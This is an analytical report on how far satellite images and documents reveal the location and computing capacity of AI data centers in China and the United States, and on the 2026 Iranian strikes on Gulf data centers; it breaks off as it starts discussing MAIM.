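
China also withdrew from, and later partly rejoined, the TOP500, a public twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The list relies on operators to run a standard test and submit the result, along with the machine's location and hardware. In November 2019 China had 228 systems on the list, more than any other country. It stopped submitting new ones in 2023, after years of American export controls, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026).

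Chinese officials have not explained the decision, but publicity had become risky. In 2021 the United States put several Chinese supercomputing centers, including the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them.

In June 2026 the same center returned to the list with LineShine, a machine built with Chinese-designed chips, and took first place. LineShine kept first place in November with a score of 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The return seems limited to showing off one machine. China had 30 systems on the June list, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), but only 18 in November, which suggests that few other Chinese operators have started submitting again.

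The list has never revealed much about frontier AI data centers. LineShine contains no advanced AI chips, and it came fourth on a test closer to AI work. American companies are about as secretive as Chinese ones on this list, since most of the big American cloud companies don't submit their AI systems either. The policy researcher Jimmy Goodrich told Reuters that LineShine would not be in the top five if they did.

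Foreign researchers sometimes withhold details about Chinese systems. Epoch AI has a separate database of GPU clusters, which lists groups of AI chips instead of buildings. It rounds the figures for Chinese entries, probably to protect its sources. An exact number can make the source document easy to find. A search for 384 H200 chips would probably turn up the Binhai tender, while a search for "about 400" would not. Officials who found the document could remove it or restrict similar ones. However, other researchers cannot easily check a rounded entry.

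Epoch AI is less cautious. Its database of data center sites names the Huawei campus at Horinger and estimates its capacity to the nearest thousand H100 equivalents. This may be because its estimates for Horinger use satellite images as well as company disclosures, and Chinese officials cannot take the images offline.

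## How much can satellite images reveal without documents?

Satellite images can show that a large data center exists, how far construction has progressed and roughly how much power its computing equipment could use. They can't show which chips are inside or who uses them. In the United States, permits and company filings often provide this information. For Chinese sites, analysts have to make more assumptions, and a wrong one about the chips can distort an estimate of computing capacity far more than misreading the image.

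### From cooling equipment to computing capacity

Epoch AI has published a detailed method for sizing AI data centers from images. Its researchers usually learn of a site from an announcement, a news report, a social media post or another database. If they know only the city or county, they search images of the area for large buildings with heavy cooling and electrical equipment outside. They sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

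Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 meters per pixel, are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and when roofs appeared. Identifying cooling units and counting their fans requires about 30 centimeters per pixel or better. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, a large expense for a volunteer but a negligible one for a government.

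Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system is a guide to the site's power. Epoch AI's researchers studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that estimates a unit's capacity from its type and visible dimensions. They then calculate:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

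To estimate IT power, the researchers divide cooling capacity by a cooling overhead, because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. Cooling capacity therefore lies somewhere between IT power and the site's total power capacity. The ratio of total power capacity to IT power is the peak PUE, which the researchers assume is 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless they have better evidence. For one building at Google's Omaha site, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in the permit. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would be between about 175 and 210 MW.

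The next step is to convert power into computing capacity:

- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)
- Computing capacity in H100e = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

This overhead covers the other equipment that comes with the chips, such as ordinary processors and networking. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, the researchers use 1.74. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, they infer it from their estimates of which chips the owner had at the time, assuming a company installs chips about three months after buying them. The method therefore works best when the owner is known. At the VNET campus in Ulanqab, Epoch AI marks ByteDance's ownership as speculative, so the chip type is less certain too.

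### How wrong the power estimates can be

According to the product specifications, a site's real cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, the model's prediction was nearly exact. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI concludes that 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

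For Huawei's Horinger campus, which Epoch AI put at 170 MW in November 2026, a factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of about 121 to 238 MW. The true value should fall outside such a range about one time in five. For the VNET campus, estimated at 221 MW in October, the range is 158 to 309 MW. These ranges overlap too much to tell which campus has more power.

The error in China may be larger than the stated factor. Epoch AI adjusted its cooling model using the same reference data it used to measure the errors, so the model would probably do somewhat worse on new sites. Those data also presumably come mainly from the United States, where permits and company statements provide figures to check the estimates against.

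Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. When Epoch AI's researchers first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling system for another and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They corrected the estimate after they learned what the equipment was. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can each house tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

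Heim and Pilz doubted that images could reveal much about a site's chips or power use. The Federation of American Scientists' study defends broad estimates of capacity, but it is not an independent test of the method because its author had helped to annotate images for Epoch AI. It also contains some support for the skeptics. It reports that Epoch AI's estimates for the first Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The published figure falls within that range, but the range is too wide to be much help in comparing sites.

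Colossus 2 is a better test because SpaceX later published figures. Epoch AI estimated that the cooling equipment visible at the site in September 2025 could support 200 MW. SpaceX's filing gave about 210 MW of computing power for the first cluster, which Epoch AI believes was running by October. Epoch AI converts that figure to 239 MW of IT power. For June 2026, the visible cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW, while Epoch AI used the filing to estimate 946 MW. The estimates from cooling alone were 16 and 10 percent lower than the ones that used SpaceX's figures. The June comparison is weaker because the filing described an expansion that SpaceX still expected to make.

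Heim and Pilz were probably too pessimistic about power, at least for very large sites with visible cooling. They still seem to be right about the number and type of chips.

Additional sources help in estimating a site's power even when they disagree, because an analyst can see which figures are out of line. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's six sources give between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building. The highest figure is 37 percent above the lowest, a spread nearly as wide as the method's usual error. Epoch AI chose 147 MW, or about 1.18 GW for all eight buildings, close to the announced 1.2 GW. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has no comparable set of sources, and its estimate is based on images, the cooling model and an assumption about the chips.

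### The same power, but different chips

The table gives Epoch AI's latest estimates for the five sites. The last column is the number of H100e divided by the IT power.

| Site | Date of estimate | IT power | Computing capacity | Chips | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | End of November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | Nvidia B200 and B300, largely disclosed | 1,180 |
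| Stargate Abilene, Texas | End of November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | Nvidia Blackwell, disclosed | 1,240 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | October 30, 2026 | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | Huawei Ascend 910C, assumed | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | November 6, 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C, assumed | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | July 14, 2026 | 169 MW | 32,000 H100e | Nvidia H20, assumed | 190 |

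Horinger and Zhangbei have nearly the same estimated power, but Horinger's estimated computing capacity is two and a half times Zhangbei's. The difference comes entirely from the chips Epoch AI assumes each site contains. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with American export controls, and its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic is about 15 percent of an H100's.

Globaia, which makes data visualizations, published a copy of Epoch AI's data in September 2026 that lists 213,211 H20 chips at Zhangbei. That figure almost certainly comes from dividing 169 MW by about 793 watts, the assumed share of the site's power for each chip, rather than from an inventory. If Zhangbei had chips like those at Colossus 2, with the same computing capacity per megawatt, it would have about 200,000 H100e. The power estimate is probably right to within a factor of 1.4, but a completely wrong guess about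 the chips could make the estimate of computing capacity wrong by a factor of six.

American export controls make such guesses harder in China. A large American site that opened in 2026 very likely has recent chips from Nvidia, Google or Amazon, depending on who owns it. A Chinese site might have Huawei chips of several generations, H20s that Nvidia sold legally, or smuggled chips several times as fast. The H100e unit also undervalues the H20 for inference, which means running a finished model for users, because an H20 has more memory than an H100. The figure of 32,000 H100e may therefore understate how useful Zhangbei is for inference.

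Epoch AI estimates that Zhangbei cost $6.4 billion, the same as Horinger. But it calculates cost by multiplying a site's power by a fixed price per watt, regardless of which chips the site uses, so the matching estimates aren't additional evidence that the sites are alike.

### Is the equipment running?

A completed building may contain few chips, as the idle racks in Ulanqab show, so analysts also look for signs of activity. Epoch AI found several at Horinger. In images from June 2025, some fans on the first building had colored smears. A satellite can record each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears in the image. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above some cooling towers. At Zhangbei in December 2025, Epoch AI saw snow in the fan openings of some cooling units. Those units were probably off, because warm air from a running unit would have melted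 the snow.

The Federation of American Scientists' study expresses less confidence in this kind of evidence. It says that images are much better suited to tracking construction than ongoing operation, and that nobody can determine a fan's speed from them. The smears at Horinger show that some equipment was on, but not how many chips there were or how heavily they were being used. Thermal images may eventually help. The company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can map heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, and the study suggests that it would be able to detect heat from data centers.

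Epoch AI dated the openings at the VNET campus by allowing three months for fitting out, without using signs of activity. Its October 2026 estimate for the campus uses no high-resolution image taken after May 6, and the estimate for Zhangbei, dated July 2026, uses none taken after December 2025. An analyst who wants to know what is at a Chinese site today should therefore check the date of the last image as well as the date of the page.

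Horinger is the best documented of these Chinese sites, and Epoch AI's estimate for it depends on much more than images. Epoch AI used a local government announcement to establish that another building was complete around September 23, 2026. It expects that building to open in late December, raising the campus to 216 MW and 104,000 H100e. For a building due in 2028, it relied on a reported capacity of 100,000 chips.

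Epoch AI's estimate also assumes that Huawei uses 76 percent of the capacity of its Horinger buildings, which is the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone that contains the campus. Huawei's own share could be quite different. If every rack were in use, the campus would have about 224 MW of IT power instead of 170, and if only half were, it would have about 112. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the campus's full capacity for AI at up to 286 MW, and 76 percent of that is almost exactly the 216 MW that Epoch AI expects in December.

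Images provided part of the evidence that Horinger is an AI site. One of its three zones lacks the cooling capacity that AI equipment normally needs, so Epoch AI does not count it toward the site's AI capacity. For the other two zones, Cottier and Bye also rely on Huawei documents indicating that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. An analyst with only the images would know that Horinger was a large data center that used a lot of power, but would have less reason to think that it trained AI models.

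### Checking what companies announce

Documents can also be wrong, including in the United States. For example, xAI's 12-month schedule for Colossus 2 implied that the site would reach about 1 GW by February 2026.

An image from January 13, 2026 showed that this was very unlikely. According to Epoch AI, the site had 239 MW of IT power, or about 335 MW in total if its peak PUE was 1.4. One new group of cooling units was almost complete, but two more were still under construction. The site had the equivalent of 278,000 H100s, the same as in October. Someone who relied on the company's schedule would have expected roughly three times as much power as Colossus 2 had, and would have had to wait months for SpaceX's filing to learn otherwise.

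The schedule was less accurate about the date than about the eventual size. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and by the end of November 2026 its estimate was 1.475 million. Epoch AI also used images to identify a delay at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where construction of the second phase paused in January 2025.

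The Federation of American Scientists' study documents a similar case in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data center in Ajman were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", according to the study. But the company had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

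Sometimes the images support a company. The same study counted 12 gas turbines at the first Colossus in October 2025, fewer than the 15 on its permit. Analysts can check Chinese claims in the same way, as long as governments let satellite companies sell the images. For example, they could watch whether Envision adds enough cooling equipment in Ulanqab for the 2 GW it has announced.

### How much of China is missing from the public database?

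Epoch AI's database has few Chinese sites. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of the data, counts three among the 86 sites in September 2026, or 3.5 percent. These were probably Zhangbei, Horinger and the VNET campus. The database had grown to 99 sites by the end of November, but Epoch AI's overview does not give a number for China.

China's share of the world's AI computing capacity is considerably larger than that. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from October 27, 2026 that about 10 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated 15 percent for China and 75 percent for the United States. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one measured the combined performance of the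 systems the paper found, while the later one uses customs records and Chinese production data.

Comparing a share of sites with a share of computing capacity is also misleading, because sites vary widely in size. China's share of the database is even smaller by capacity than by number of sites. Zhangbei, Horinger and the VNET campus together have about 236,000 H100e, or 1.7 percent of the 13.9 million H100e in Globaia's copy of the data for the start of September.

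The three sites hold roughly 8 percent of China's own capacity, according to two rough calculations. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million H100e, and the three sites had about 158,000, or 8 percent, at the end of 2025. China's official total for the end of July 2026 is equivalent to about 2.5 million H100s, if it counts 16-bit arithmetic. The three sites then had about 196,000, again 8 percent. The two results agree partly by luck, since the estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

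The database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3. If it covers 8 percent of China's capacity, and China has a tenth of the total, it must cover about half the capacity elsewhere. The public can therefore find about six times as large a share of AI computing capacity outside China as inside it. At the low end of Epoch AI's confidence interval for worldwide coverage, the ratio would still be about four.

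### Is the gap due to secrecy?

Globaia attributes China's small number of sites to the limits of what researchers can verify from open sources. That is part of the explanation, but Epoch AI also started with American sites. It launched its database with 13 American sites in November 2025 and had 75 sites in several parts of the world by August 4, 2026, according to its *AI Data Centers*. Epoch AI set a lower size threshold for sites outside the United States, which should have increased the Chinese count. But it mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and some of China's may be older. Alibaba Cloud, which now operates nearly half of Ulanqab's data centers, opened its first project there in 2020, according to Caixin Global (2026).

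The best evidence that effort matters comes from the research company SemiAnalysis. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) describe how the company mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data center facilities, belonging to over 60 operators, with a total capacity of more than 24 GW. They say little was known about China earlier partly because most primary sources are in Chinese, and because several of the largest data center owners and the biggest tenant publish no stock market filings. Published estimates of China's capacity had differed by a factor of 15.

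Researchers who read Chinese documents can evidently find many more than three sites. But SemiAnalysis mapped data centers of all kinds, and finding one doesn't establish that it contains AI chips. SemiAnalysis also sells its data, so other researchers can't easily check each building. By its figures, China has over 40 percent as much data center capacity as the United States, which SemiAnalysis expects to have 56 GW at the end of 2026. But the October estimates give China only about 14 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States. China must therefore have many data centers with ordinary servers, older chips or empty racks, and an analyst would have to separate these from the AI sites.

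Public counts are also too low because researchers withhold some of what they know. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* omits the names and links of Chinese entries and rounds their figures. Epoch AI keeps the full data private.

The size of Chinese sites is a further explanation, at least if size means computing capacity. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye put Horinger at roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2 (81,000 H100e against 1.112 million). By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million, which lowered the ratio to 5.5 percent. The ratio would return to 7 percent if Horinger's next building opened on schedule and Colossus 2 stayed the same size. Such ratios go out of date quickly because, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

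Chinese sites are less unusual in their use of power. The three in the database average 187 MW, compared with 159 MW for all 99 sites. SemiAnalysis's figures give an average of about 24 MW for Chinese facilities and about 17 MW for those elsewhere. These averages are crude, but they don't suggest that Chinese data centers are too small to see. Chinese sites use slower chips, so a satellite analyst would usually find one easier to spot than an American site with equal computing capacity.

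This suggests that Epoch AI counts few Chinese sites mainly because of where its researchers began their search and how hard it is to confirm which buildings contain AI chips. There is less evidence that China has hidden the buildings themselves. Nobody has tested this properly, for example by searching images of all ten official clusters for sites above 100 MW and comparing the results with company records.

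Even a complete list of sites in China would leave out much of the computing capacity Chinese companies use. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October 2026 that Chinese companies' access to foreign clouds was equivalent to about 1 million H100s that year and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came before the American rule on remote access took effect in November. If the 2026 figure is right, the capacity rented abroad equaled about 40 percent of the official total inside China.

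New Chinese sites will probably be larger. Epoch AI projects that the VNET campus will reach 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027, and DeepSeek's planned site would eventually be about 1 GW. In the summer of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had powered up a 1 GW data center that used only Chinese chips, but the source did not disclose its location. A finished site of that size should be easy to spot in satellite images. It may already be mapped under another company's name. Or much of it may still be empty, because, according to Tom's Hardware, China can put up a 1 GW building much faster than its factories can make the chips to fill it.

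## What did the 2026 attacks on Gulf data centers show?

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. A month later, Iran threatened to destroy a much larger AI campus near Abu Dhabi and boasted that Google could not hide it. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) calls the Amazon attacks the first time a state deliberately targeted commercial data centers in a military campaign. The attacks are also the closest thing so far to a wartime test of whether obscurity protects such sites, though a limited one, because the owners had not tried very hard to hide them.

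### The strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28. Before dawn on March 1, Iranian drones hit two UAE data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. A drone also landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it.

AWS at first reported only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one UAE site, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. On March 2 it confirmed that drones had damaged three of its facilities. AWS described structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). The next day, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a long recovery.

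AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centers that it keeps apart so that one accident cannot stop them all. In the UAE, two of the three zones went offline for more than 24 hours. The outage disrupted banks, payment companies and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf.

Some of the damage was permanent. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that on September 15 AWS gave up on restoring data stored only in one of the UAE zones. Its Bahrain region had damage in several zones and was effectively offline. Most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS was replacing the equipment but gave no date for restoring service.

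In March, AWS had mentioned only one damaged facility in Bahrain, so Iran may have hit the region again later. Bahrain's interior ministry announced fires at company facilities on April 1 and April 5 and blamed Iran for both. But it did not name a company or describe the facilities, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026).

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that claimed the drone strikes, said it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Iran's Fars News Agency gave a slightly different reason for the Bahrain strike: to identify the role of such centers in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Taken literally, this means Iran attacked the site partly to learn what it was used for. The US military uses Amazon's cloud but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations, so it is unclear whether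 the damaged buildings were used for military work.

It is also unclear how Iran found the buildings. Amazon announces which countries its cloud regions are in but generally does not disclose the addresses of individual data centers, yet Iran still hit two of them directly. *From battlefields to data centres* (2026), a commentary in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, argues that data centers are easy to detect and disrupt because they are unprotected and often as large as small cities. Builders, utility workers and customers will also know where they are, so Iran may not have needed satellites.

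### Eighteen companies and a building in Dubai

Iran then widened its threats. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) cites a March finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Iran's target list had grown to 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE.

On March 31, the IRGC published a list of 18 companies whose facilities it would treat as military targets. According to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*, the IRGC accused American technology and AI companies of helping to choose and track the people assassinated in Iran. It said that from 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1, it would attack one of the companies' facilities for each new assassination. It told employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometer to evacuate.

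The 18 companies on the list included Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle and the Emirati AI company G42. They also included the bank JP Morgan and the aircraft maker Boeing, although news reports usually describe all 18 as technology companies. The list did not include Amazon, which Iran had already attacked, or OpenAI.

On April 2, Iran claimed to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai. The city's media office called the claim "fake news". A day later, it confirmed that debris from an aerial interception had fallen on the facade of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, a business district. It called the incident minor and said no one was injured. Dubai has not acknowledged an attack on a data center, and the debris doesn't show what Iran was aiming at.

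### The threat to Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned 1 GW campus in the desert south of Abu Dhabi. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate it. In April 2026 it was still under construction, with a first phase of 200 MW due by the end of the year.

On April 3, Iran released a video in which Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a military spokesman, threatened retaliation if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. In the passage that w.media quotes, he promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and information technology facilities belonging to Israel, and of similar companies in the region with American shareholders. The video identified Stargate by cutting to images of its construction site, though Zolfaghari did not name it in that passage.

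Stargate UAE seems to be the first frontier AI data center that a state has publicly threatened to destroy. The Next Web calls the threat the IRGC's first against a particular installation, but that is hard to reconcile with the earlier list of 29 facilities. Iran had not attacked Stargate UAE by April 6, and a ceasefire was in place by April 9.

On-screen text read, "Nothing stays hidden from our sight, though hidden by Google." According to The Next Web, the video opened with a blurred satellite view of the site and then switched to sharp night-vision footage. Neither that article nor w.media's established whether Google had masked the site.

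Google could have masked the campus, since it has blurred military facilities in Belgium, France and Germany at those governments' request, according to PolitiFact's *After Russia invaded Ukraine, Google Maps “opened all military and strategic facilities”*. But online maps combine images of different ages, and the partners had announced the campus only in May 2025, so Google may have been showing an old picture. An old picture would normally show empty desert instead of a blur, although the video's makers could have added the blur for effect.

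The answer matters little for the site's security. Google mostly displays images that other companies and governments have taken, so hiding a place on its map does not hide it from anyone who can get the images elsewhere. The companies had also announced the project themselves.

### How much obscurity did Iran have to overcome?

Iran needed to know very little about the Amazon sites to target them. It justified the attacks by the work that data centers supposedly did for the American military, but it chose its targets mainly by who owned them. In the April video, having American shareholders was enough to make a company a target. Amazon runs its cloud under its own name, so Iran did not have to trace shell companies to identify the owner. Nor did it have to find out which customers used the chips, and many of those who lost service had nothing to do with the war.

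A state that wanted to stop one company's AI project would have a harder task. The Amazon sites were regional commercial data centers, not known to be training frontier models. Stargate UAE might one day train them, but when Iran threatened it, the campus was unfinished and its owners had already advertised it. The Gulf attacks therefore support the view that poor attribution does not protect a site from an attacker with a crude goal, but they provide almost no evidence about whether poor attribution would stop a more selective attacker.

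The sites in the UAE and Bahrain were also across the Gulf from Iran, which was already at war, and within reach of fairly cheap drones. Memphis is thousands of kilometers from Chinese territory, and Ulanqab is thousands of kilometers from American territory, so finding them would be a much smaller part of the work of attacking them.

The attacks are also hard to treat as a test because the public knows which data centers Iran hit, but not which ones it looked for and failed to find. If a company had hidden a site in Dubai, nobody would have reported it.

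In response to the attacks, the UAE was considering underground data centers in September for physical protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

### Who can get satellite images of whom?

Almost anyone can buy satellite images of a large building. Planet Labs, an American company, has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the world's land about once a day. Its American competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, sells images sharp enough to show objects about 30 centimeters across. Airbus in Europe charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany offer images from other countries' satellites.

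American companies turn some customers away. Vantor, for example, says it sells nothing to Chinese entities. But China hardly depends on American companies for images. It had more than 640 commercial remote-sensing satellites in orbit this spring and launched over 120 in 2025, according to Chinese state media figures in a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, a Greek newspaper. The largest group, Jilin-1, has more than 150 satellites, which state media say can photograph any place up to 40 times a day. That may be an exaggeration, but a few clear images a year would be enough to follow a data center's construction.

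China's military also has its own satellites. OTH Intelligence Group, an American consulting firm, told a congressional commission in 2024 that the Chinese military had become better at locating and tracking American assets, including ships at sea. A data center is much easier to keep track of than a ship because it doesn't move.

China can certainly photograph a data center in Tennessee, since even Iran can photograph sites in the United States. Iran's Khayyam satellite took a picture of the Vogtle nuclear power plant in Georgia, according to The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury*, which describes Khayyam as the country's only high-resolution imaging satellite. The Financial Times found that in 2024 Iran acquired another satellite, which a Chinese company had built and launched.

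American companies and agencies can photograph Inner Mongolia just as easily, so satellite access explains little of why the public knows more about American AI sites than Chinese ones. Most of the difference comes from documents.

But a country that relies on another's satellites can lose access to them. In 2025, the United States temporarily cut Ukraine off from commercial images that the American government had bought. CJR reports that Vantor then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own imaging systems.

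### Where did MizarVision's pictures come from?

In late February, as American forces gathered for the war, a Chinese company called MizarVision began posting annotated satellite images of them. The company has no satellites of its own and uses AI to find and label equipment in other companies' images. It published the locations of aircraft carriers and counted the aircraft by type at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Iran later attacked some of the facilities shown in the posts, but FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reported that it was unclear whether Iran had used the images.

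Hu Bo, a Peking University professor who runs a project tracking American forces in the South China Sea, told the newsletter Pekingnology that he was "100% sure" the pictures came from American and European satellites, although many observers assumed they came from Chinese ones. An analyst can use the time and contents of an image to estimate where the satellite was, then look for a match among published orbits. Hu also thought the level of detail matched that of Western satellite images.

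The companies dispute this, at least in part:

- A MizarVision representative told the South China Morning Post that it used both Western and Chinese commercial sources, but would not identify the source of any particular image.
- Vantor denied selling images to any Chinese entity.
- Planet said MizarVision was not a customer and that it had checked the company's wartime posts and found none of its own images, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. Chinese state media had earlier reported that MizarVision used Planet's images.
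- Airbus said that a congressman's letter linking it to MizarVision contained many inaccuracies.

These statements are mostly compatible. Hu was talking about images from before the war, while Planet had checked those posted during it. MizarVision could also have obtained Western images through a reseller without the original company's knowledge. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, believes that MizarVision buys many of its images from Jilin-1. MizarVision itself says it uses a mixture of sources, which seems the most likely explanation.

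The American government treated publishing images and supplying them to Iran as separate offenses. On May 8, the State Department announced sanctions over satellite images that it said had enabled Iranian strikes on American forces (*Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks*, 2026). According to an American government editorial carried by VOA, MizarVision published open-source images of military activity, while another Chinese company, The Earth Eye, provided images to Iran. Both accusations concern American forces, and neither shows that Iran used Chinese images to find the Amazon data centers.

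Retired Chinese officers welcomed MizarVision's work. Yue Gang, a former colonel, said the company could supplement China's national intelligence. Song Zhongping, a former military instructor, said its posts demonstrated a capability and advertised it. Both spoke before the attacks on Amazon, so their remarks do not show what Chinese officers think about attacking data centers. The Chinese government kept its distance from the war and joined Pakistan in calling for an immediate ceasefire.

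### Could withholding images hide a data center?

American satellite companies have needed a federal license since 1992. Each license lets the government order the company to withhold images on national security grounds, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used this power. At the start of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In 2020, the government revised the rules to limit restrictions to the smallest area and shortest period necessary. It also acknowledged that foreign satellites can produce much of the same imagery.

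In the war with Iran, the companies withheld images without a formal order. Planet's restrictions changed several times:

- On March 6, it delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days.
- Around March 10, it extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran and nearby allied bases.
- On April 4, it withheld images of the region indefinitely, going back to about March 9, with exceptions that it would decide case by case.
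- By July 5, it had restored access, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).
- In November, news organizations again reported restrictions, which covered Gaza and southern Lebanon as well, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026).

It is unclear whether Planet imposed new limits in the fall or had never fully lifted the old ones. In March, Planet and Vantor said that no government had ordered their restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April, Planet told customers that the American government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images voluntarily, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Vantor said it had received no explicit request and was following its own long-standing policies. Both companies depend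 heavily on government contracts, so they may comply with a request almost as readily as with an order.

The stated purpose of the indefinite delay in releasing satellite images was to stop Iran from using them against American and allied forces. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought a two-week delay would achieve that, and guessed that officials wanted an indefinite one because earlier images had embarrassed them. Satellite images had helped show that an American strike probably hit an Iranian school, killing 175 people.

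Delaying the release of satellite images helps protect things that move, such as aircraft, because a picture of one on a runway may be useless after two weeks. A picture of a data center stays useful for as long as the building stands. Planet's restrictions also left its older images available, and reporters kept using them, so anyone who wanted to locate a data center finished before March could have used a picture from February.

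Withholding new images can still hide recent changes, such as whether a new building has opened or how badly an attack has damaged one, but even that did not work very well in the Gulf. The Washington Post reported in May that at least 228 structures or items of equipment had been hit across 15 American bases and other military sites. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) says the Post's reporters started with 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free European images.

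American restrictions on satellite images could not hide a large AI site from China, which has its own satellites. They would mostly affect people who rely on commercial images, including researchers who use them to estimate the computing capacity of data centers. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee has nevertheless asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the federal Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply its own images of places American companies stop showing.

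## Which side is easier to target, and does that make a strike more likely?

The United States and China can each photograph any large data center in the other country. American sites are still somewhat easier to target, because a foreign government can more often learn who uses them and because a few of them hold an unusually large amount of computing capacity. Whether that makes an attack more likely also depends on whether a government has a reason to attack, the military means, and a willingness to risk war with a nuclear power. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known account of why a government might attack, and it depends heavily on what each side can see.

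### Where MAIM depends on seeing the other side

The argument by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang has five steps:

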